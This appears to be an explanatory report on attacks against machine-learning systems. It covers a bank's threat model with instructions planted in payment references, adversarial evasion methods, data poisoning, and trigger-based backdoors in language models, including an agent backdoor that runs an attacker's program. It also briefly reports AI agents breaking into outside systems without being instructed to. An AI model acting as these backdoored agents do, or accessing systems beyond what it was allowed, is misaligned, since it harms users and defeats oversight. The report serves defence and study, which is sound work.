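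All these counts omit attacks that nobody detected, many that victims did not disclose, and those recorded as something else. When a fraudster learns how to get payments past a bank's classifier, for example, the bank records a fraud loss, and the attack does not appear in any database of AI incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that attacks on machine-learning systems are considerably more common than many practitioners realise. Slow attacks are particularly easy to miss. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's six-month minimum period for keeping logs may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually.

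Some counts are too high because they include incidents without an attacker. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems although no outsider had told them to. Improving the statistics will require better records. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), participants at the agency's May 2026 workshop identified evidence collection and information sharing as areas for further work.

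The evidence suggests that attacks through stolen passwords and badly configured software are common. Attacks that use planted instructions are spreading but are still mostly crude. Sophisticated attacks on the model itself seem rare, except against fraud and spam filters, which criminals have always had a reason to test.

### A threat model for the bank

Suppose the bank launches its assistant with permission to read accounts but not to issue refunds. Its security team begins by matching each asset with the people who might want it and the ways they could reach it.

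| Asset | Likely attackers | Entry points |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | Criminals | Payments that the classifier scores; employees' accounts |
| Customers' records | Criminals, insiders, states | Employees' accounts; cloud storage; the assistant's account lookup |
| Classifier and its training data | Criminals, insiders | Payments that enter the next training run; suppliers' code |
| Trust in the assistant's answers | Criminals, pranksters | Chat messages; text in payment references |
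| Working service | Extortionists, states | Public website; cloud accounts |

The team then ranks three attacks. In one, a criminal uses an employee's stolen password to copy customer records. In another, a fraudster tests the classifier until altered payments get through. In the third, a thief sends customers small payments with an instruction to the assistant in the reference field. As long as the assistant can only read accounts, that instruction will probably cause nothing worse than a false answer, such as a fake number for the bank's fraud line.

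The team compares the attacks by multiplying the expected number of successful attacks a year by the loss from each one. The $5 million loss for a data breach is close to IBM's reported global average of $4.99 million, and the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Attack | Successes a year | Loss from each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 0.1 | $5 million | $500,000 |
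| Payments that fool the classifier | 400 | $500 | $200,000 |
| Planted instruction, assistant can only read | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Planted instruction, assistant can issue refunds | 3,000 | $300 | $900,000 |

If the assistant can't issue refunds, the stolen password ranks first, even though that attack succeeds only once in ten years, and the planted instruction ranks last. If the bank lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $300, the planted instruction moves to first place. A successful instruction now pays the thief directly, without a customer having to fall for a fake phone number, so he has reason to send thousands of them even though the model is no easier to fool. Customers who would never attack a bank's computers may also try to talk the assistant into a refund.

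The 3,000 refunds are a guess, but the team doesn't need an exact figure. At $300 each, false refunds cost more than the stolen password once there are more than about 1,667 a year, or between four and five a day. The team can ask whether an organised group could obtain that many before anyone noticed. If it could, the bank might require a clerk to approve further refunds once the assistant has paid out $1,000 in a day. That would limit losses from refunds made without a clerk to $365,000 a year, and the planted instruction would drop to second, behind the stolen password.

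## Can a model be made to withstand manipulated inputs?

In the bank's threat model, a fraudster alters payments until the classifier lets them through. Researchers have studied such evasion, and the adversarial examples it relies on, mainly in image classifiers, because anyone can see whether an altered picture still shows the same object. Training can make these classifiers much harder to fool, but mostly with the kinds of change the developer planned for, and it usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

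### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one classifies images of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and labels an image "stop sign" when the total score is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most e lowers the score most by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights, each by the full e. The score then falls by e times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights average 0.1 in absolute value and e is 0.01, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. An image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range.

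Random changes of the same size shift the score far less, because most of them cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and the attacker chose the direction of each pixel's change at random, the typical shift would be about 0.03. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still be easy to fool on purpose. Larger inputs give the attacker more influence. With 10,000 pixels and the same average weight, the attacker could shift the score by 10.

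Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range left the digits readable to people but raised the model's error rate to 99%.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so the "fast gradient sign method" uses the gradient instead, which gives the rate at which the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) rises as each pixel gets brighter. The method moves every pixel by the same amount, e, in whichever direction raises the loss. It made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The same altered image often fools several separately trained models, so an attacker can prepare it on a model of their own.

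The linear account is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an input. The original and altered inputs lay in different linear regions, and the network's output changed slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. A single large step based on the starting gradient can therefore miss the most damaging change. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

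### Training on the worst case

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on altered inputs paired with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method and cut the network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) developed the many-step version that most later work builds on.

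The developer is solving a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, f the model, θ its weights and L the loss. δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner part finds the change that produces the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible.

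For a linear classifier, the inner part has an exact answer, the shift of e times the sum of the absolute weights. For a neural network, the developer has to search for an answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their S let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its range.

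1. Start from a training image and add a small random change that stays within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has had ten such moves.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that it does better on the altered image, then go on to the next one.

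Steps 2 to 4 are called projected gradient ascent, and the "projection" is the correction in step 3. The developer has to repeat the search each time an image comes up in training, because the weights have changed and the old altered images no longer show the model's weaknesses.

The search may also miss the worst change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported that searches from different random starting points often ended with similar losses. This suggests that the search is good enough for training, but it does not rule out a worse change.

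### Guarantees from added noise

A model that withstands the attacks used in testing may still be vulnerable to others. Many defences that looked sound later failed against attacks designed to beat them. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

The most widely used method for large models is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so those changes have little effect on the answer.

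Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this protection extends. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the system's answer, where

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

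The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof shows that, of all classifiers with the measured pA, the one that would suffer most from the attacker's change is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. For that classifier, a change of length d lowers the probability of the right answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s). In the example, the probability falls from 99% to 91% when d is 0.5, to 63% when d is 1.0, and to 50% when d is 1.16, where the runner-up becomes equally likely. Every other classifier with the same pA does at least as well, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the model works internally.

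R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of length 1 could take one value from its minimum to its maximum, or move 1,000 values by 8/255 each. This is small for a large image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by 4/255 would move the image a distance of about 6, far outside the guarantee.

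The system cannot calculate pA exactly, so it has to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The system abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can make it abstain often with changes slightly smaller than R, so the certificate protects the integrity of the answer but does not guarantee that the service stays available.

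### Where robust accuracy stands

Researchers compare defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a set of four methods that needs no tuning for each model, so developers cannot inflate their results by choosing weak attack settings.

The figures below for undefended models come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 defended models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The limit is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value.

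| Test | Limit | Leading defended model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Bunzel's ImageNet figure may be slightly too high because it was measured only with AutoAttack. The model uses MeanSparse, an addition that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which put it in second place. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, another MeanSparse model fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

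Progress at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard has been slow. Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the best model still fails on about one image in four when an attacker can make changes people would hardly notice.

Certified accuracy has improved more. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, with a model that classified 57% of unaltered images correctly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues reached 64%, with 79% on unaltered images. Their system removes the added noise with a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, and then classifies the cleaned copy. The cleaning introduces its own errors, so they trained the classifier on cases where those errors were especially misleading. They tested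 only 100 images, so the 64% could be off by nine or ten points in either direction.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, so it needs no sampling. If the winning class has a large enough lead, no small change to the input can overturn it, and this guarantee is certain rather than 99.9% likely. The largest model, with two billion weights, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model of the same type. But it classified only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, which is too low for most uses.

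### What scale has bought

Larger models and more data have made much of modern AI more capable, so researchers have tried the same approach here. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models, varying their size and the amount of artificial training data, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas showed that earlier developers had used models too large for their data. With a better balance, a model less than a third the size of the previous record holder beat it by about one point with the same amount of computing. A larger run produced the model that leads the CIFAR-10 table.

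The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record model used a little over 10^21, about a billionth as many. These predictions assume the training methods of the time, so a better algorithm could change them.

Part of the gap comes from invalid images in the test. Three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, looked at the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best model. The judges had so much trouble with 727 of these that the researchers classified them as invalid. In some, the attack had removed any recognisable object, and in others it had convincingly turned one thing into another, such as a horse into a different animal. Without the invalid images, the model's score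 rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three team members' estimated accuracy on the full test is 90.46%, which is close to the predicted ceiling, though three colleagues are a small sample.

Larger models trained on more data tend to withstand cruder manipulation better, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models on images with geometric patterns laid over them, unusual artistic styles, blur and other visible distortions. The attack success rate was the share of images a model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. This rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects partly overlap.

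Careful selection of data mattered too. DINOv2-G, the most robust model in the test, failed on 10.3% of images. Two SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as much data, did slightly worse. The distortions were not optimised against each model, as an attacker with access to its gradients would do, so the results are good evidence about careless or improvised attacks but weak evidence about determined ones.

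Language models that accept images have the same weakness, and attackers can target them through both images and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training to these models, using it both when the image-reading part is first trained and later when the whole model learns to follow instructions. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, proof and affordable scaling across the attacks that matter for deployed models of this kind.

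### The cost in accuracy and computation

If a developer reports only that a defended model is 84% accurate, a buyer cannot tell how much the defence reduced its accuracy. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing defended models with undefended ones of the same design. On unaltered images, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These comparisons are fairer than those with the best undefended model, which often has a stronger design. They may still understate the loss on ImageNet, because Bunzel used scores from undefended models trained with older recipes rather than improved ones.

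The linear case shows why making a model robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If an attacker can change every feature by up to e, the classifier's margin in favour of the correct answer can shrink by as much as e times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights, and the classifier may stop using features that each carry only a little evidence, even though together they may have been quite useful on ordinary inputs.

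Researchers disagree about whether defending a model must make it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis from 2019 that found the loss inherent, as well as later work arguing that better definitions or training methods can remove it. Some evidence supports the later work. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. On ImageNet, defended models' average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024. MixedNUTS, which combines a defended classifier with an ordinary one, came within 4.3 points of the best undefended model on CIFAR-10. But of the 184 defended models for which Bunzel found a baseline, only two beat it on unaltered images, both by less than half a point, so a buyer today should expect some loss of accuracy.

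The two main defences, adversarial training and smoothing, require extra computing at different times. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, an adversarial training step with ten search steps per image takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary training step. The finished model takes no more computing to run than an undefended model of the same size. Smoothing can use a classifier that someone else has already trained, but it multiplies the computing needed for every answer by 100 or more. A company that classifies millions of inputs a day would usually prefer adversarial training, because the extra computing is needed only during training.

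### Do real attackers make small changes?

Critics of this research say that few attackers limit themselves to the small changes it studies. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or add a border, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. Protection against one kind of change often doesn't extend to another. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a classifier on images covered with certain geometric patterns, it handled new shapes but not new colours. People, by contrast, correctly classified more than 93% of a set of pattern-covered images even when the patterns were strongest.

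Certificates have the same limitation, because each one covers only the changes named in its proof. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that an attacker needs only one route the defender has left open.

Defenders of the research accept that small changes are a simplified stand-in for real attacks, but say researchers chose the problem because it was hard enough to drive progress and because solving it was necessary for robustness in the real world. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) presents this argument as an opposing view. A classifier that cannot withstand an attacker limited to small changes has little chance against one who can make those changes and others. The problem is also unusually well defined. Its rules fit in one line, the correct answer is nearly always obvious, and laboratories can compare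 their results directly.

This reply justifies the research, but it doesn't justify using the leaderboard to decide what a company should buy. A poor score is a clear warning if attackers can submit any digital file they like. It matters less for a camera at a factory gate, where an attacker cannot set the value of each pixel. A good score offers little reassurance in either case because it covers only one small family of changes. A company should list the changes its own attackers can make and test the model against those.

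### Which features can a fraudster change?

The fraudster chooses the payment's amount, time, recipient and message, but cannot quickly change the age of the account or the bank's records of the recipient. The bank can therefore define its own S as the set of payments a fraudster could make.

Suppose the classifier is linear and has 1,000 features with weights averaging 0.1, and 30 of these features depend on the fraudster's choices. Nobody checks whether a payment still resembles the original, so he can make large changes to those 30. Moving each by 0.5 can shift the score by 30 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5, whereas moving each by 0.01 would shift it by only 0.03, which is harmless. A defence against tiny changes to all 1,000 features would protect features he cannot change, such as the account's age, but would not stop him from halving the amount.

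The figure of 1.5 is an upper limit. Some features change together, such as the payment amount and its ratio to the customer's usual payment, so the attacker cannot always push both in the direction that helps him. Some changes also cost him money, since he steals less with a smaller payment.

For adversarial training, the bank would take past frauds, search for the version of each that would still be profitable but receive the lowest fraud score, and train the classifier to recognise it. It could leave genuine payments unchanged, because honest customers do not try to make their payments look fraudulent. The bank could also rely more on features that fraudsters cannot change, but it would lose some accuracy on ordinary fraud, because the amount is a useful clue there even though fraudsters can change it.

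With a linear classifier, the bank could have an exact guarantee without adding noise. If it lowers its score threshold for holding payments by 1.5, it will hold every fraudulent payment that it would have held before the fraudster altered the payment. If the bank used a neural network, it would have to search for the worst case and could not be sure of finding it.

This guarantee would delay some honest customers' payments. If 2% of genuine payments fall into the newly covered range, a bank that handles a million payments a day will hold about 20,000 more of them. It could release most of these by asking the customer to confirm on a registered phone, a check that the fraudster cannot pass just by altering the payment.

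## Can poisoned data and tampered models be kept out?

Unlike evasion, which targets a finished model, poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself before anyone uses it. An organisation that controls its own data can make poisoning difficult, and for a small classifier it can prove that a few poisoned examples will not change a decision. Developers who train language models on the open web cannot check everything they collect. People who receive a finished model from someone else can find many backdoors with scanners, but no scanner can certify that a model is clean.

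### Where the poison goes in

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of which automatic programs called crawlers have copied from the web. To poison this stage, an attacker only needs to publish text where a crawler will find it. An attacker can also poison image collections, many of which are lists of links. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, the attacker can buy the name and put a different picture behind the link. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

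The second stage, fine-tuning, uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach the model a task or a way of answering. Fewer outsiders can influence this data, but a contractor who writes examples can, and so can the fraudster whose payments enter the bank's daily retraining data.

An attacker can also poison an assistant without touching its training. Many assistants search a store of documents for each question and pass the closest matches to the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that in an attack called PoisonedRAG, planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Adding genuine documents to the store makes such attacks only slightly less effective. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted text appeared in the top ten search results for 86% of questions when the store held 100,000 passages, and for 74% when it held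 21 million.

### Backdoors and general damage

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares language models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. The loss of quality on clean text was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share of the training data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The simplest theory gives a = 2, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, but the damage still shrank with the corrupted share. An attacker who wants this kind of harm therefore has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows, and ordinary quality tests will reveal the damage.

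A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Poisoned training examples pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Because the trigger rarely occurs in clean data, clean examples do little to correct the association. The model also performs normally in any test that leaves the trigger out.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text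 per weight, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

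The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 20 times that share for the smallest model, yet the results were similar.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

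The main experiment tested whether poisoned data could make a model write gibberish, which is a nuisance but does not steal data or run commands. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before turning the model into an assistant. When they put poisoned models through further training, the backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive. The study gives strong evidence that diluting poisoned data with clean data is a poor defence, but it does not show that 250 web pages can compromise a finished chatbot.

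### How far the number 250 carries

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous behaviour planted during pretraining lasts through later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. An ordinary file path containing a company's name triggered the backdoor, which made the agent download and run an attacker's program.

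When poison made up 0.1% of the text, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The rate on a single try was 50.9%. Clean fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. The 32-try rate rose from an average of 30% after pretraining to 92% after the first round of fine-tuning, apparently because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests.

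This attack took far more than 250 documents. At the length Hu and colleagues used, 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 documents. With 250, the attack failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500 and a rarer trigger, it succeeded on 1.4% of requests in 32 tries, in a single run. The number of documents an attacker needs may change little with the size of the model, but it depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to plant.

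The documents also have to reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that text posted as a web comment will get there. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance per page. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting 500,000 in this way would take more than 300 million pages.

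The two teams disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors became stronger as models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one brand over another, and found that fine-tuning erased more of it in larger models. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.5%, but fine-tuning reduced it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The type of behaviour planted may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change how a model talks about products, but it doesn't train the model's response to a trigger that is absent from those conversations.

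*SilentCall* (2026) reports that fine-tuning attacks on agents again depend on the number of poisoned examples. But once poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the model misbehaves even without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to notice.

### Provenance, signatures and filters

A provenance record states where each piece of data came from and who has handled it. The collector can add a cryptographic hash of each item and sign the whole list, so that later users can confirm that nothing has changed. This defeats the expired-domain attack, because the attacker's replacement picture will not match the original hash. But a signature shows only who signed the data and that it has not changed since, so it will still be valid if the data was poisoned before signing. Likewise, a dishonest supplier can validly sign a model file that it has tampered with.

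Developers who use web text can at least treat risky sources differently. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. The drawback is less genuine discussion in the training data.

Content filters are weak against poisoned data that looks normal. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering process, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check a document's form, not whether its contents are correct. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages. A trivial change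 in punctuation raised the share of its text that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Some of this material has already spread. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset prepared for pretraining. They did not show that any of it had changed a model's behaviour. But if a small absolute number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to be very accurate. One that removes 90% of an attacker's 2,500 documents still lets 250 through.

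An assistant can filter documents again when it retrieves them. With five planted documents per question, the filter in *TRIS* (2026) cut the attack success rate from 66% to 8% across 100 questions. Such filters can also reject good material. A detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) had a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 13% when the system retrieved five documents. With ten documents, the rates rose to 99% and 58%. The bank could protect its help pages more simply by letting only a few employees edit them and having a second person approve each change.

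### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee for classifiers. The developer divides the training data into separate slices, using a fixed rule based on each example's content, then trains one sub-model on each slice and combines their predictions by vote. Adding one poisoned example can therefore change only one sub-model's vote.

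Suppose the bank trains 90 sub-models, and 70 of them call a certain payment fraudulent while 20 call it genuine. Each vote the fraudster turns reduces the lead by two, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If each poisoned example turns one vote, 25 of them bring the vote to 45 to 45. The decision survives all 25 if the bank treats a tie as fraud, but only 24 if it treats a tie as genuine. In general, the number of poisoned examples a correct decision can survive is half the lead, rounded down. If a tie goes to the wrong answer, the lead is reduced by one before halving.

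The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors planted through training data, provided that the trigger would not fool the system had it been trained without the poison.

A fraudster could easily make more than 25 payments of a dollar each. The bank could make the attack harder by assigning slices by customer, so that all payments from one account go to the same sub-model. The fraudster would then need to control 26 identity-checked accounts to overturn the vote.

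The size of the guarantee depends on how much data the task needs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On the harder CIFAR-10 pictures, they reached only nine. A sub-model needs more examples to learn a harder task, so the developer must divide the data into fewer slices, which leaves fewer votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains somewhat larger guarantees by using each example in several sub-models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that voting schemes of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, in which case much larger gains may be impossible.

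Applying the method to pretraining would be impractical. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes, which would require training at least 500 language models. If these models split the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 250-document study, each would get about half a billion, less than a tenth of what the smallest model in that study received. A vote is also hard to define when the answer is a page of free text.

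### Checking a model that someone else trained

Many organisations download models from sharing sites, where the first danger is ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can hide code in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for such code, and an organisation can insist on a file format that stores only numbers. Neither precaution reveals a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

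IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

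Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the report calls large language models an unsolved problem. Inspectors also found "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that work like triggers. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. An alarm therefore does not prove tampering, although an attacker may still be able to exploit the shortcut.

Microsoft's scanner for language models relies on three signs of a backdoor. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model tends to reproduce parts of its poisoning data when given suitable prompts. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers.

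Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors planted by its researchers. It says the scanner is effective and has a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights, and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, differently each time, is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can point towards a trigger without finding it. On a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

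In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a newer method that needs only the model's weights, and correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could train the model so that other words ranked above the trigger. Current scanners are therefore worth running on any downloaded model, but a clean result mainly rules out backdoors that their makers did not try to hide.

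### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible in practice for any scanner to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

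Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models give different answers. This guarantee does not cover an inspector who can read the model's weights.

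The second construction does cover such an inspector, but only for certain simple models. One such type passes each input through randomly chosen functions and learns how much weight to give each result. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but picks "random" functions that contain a hidden pattern. Even if the bank had the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers, it could not tell this model from an honestly trained one without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

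Both results assume that the attacker trains the model or can alter it, that the inspector has only realistic computing power, and that the cryptographic problems are hard. The second result does not extend to today's large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly, but this works only if the bank knows which training procedure it wants. A little extra training does not remove the signature backdoor.

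An attacker who can only contribute data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The backdoor never forms if the attacker's secret rule is too hard to learn from those examples, and if training can learn it, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

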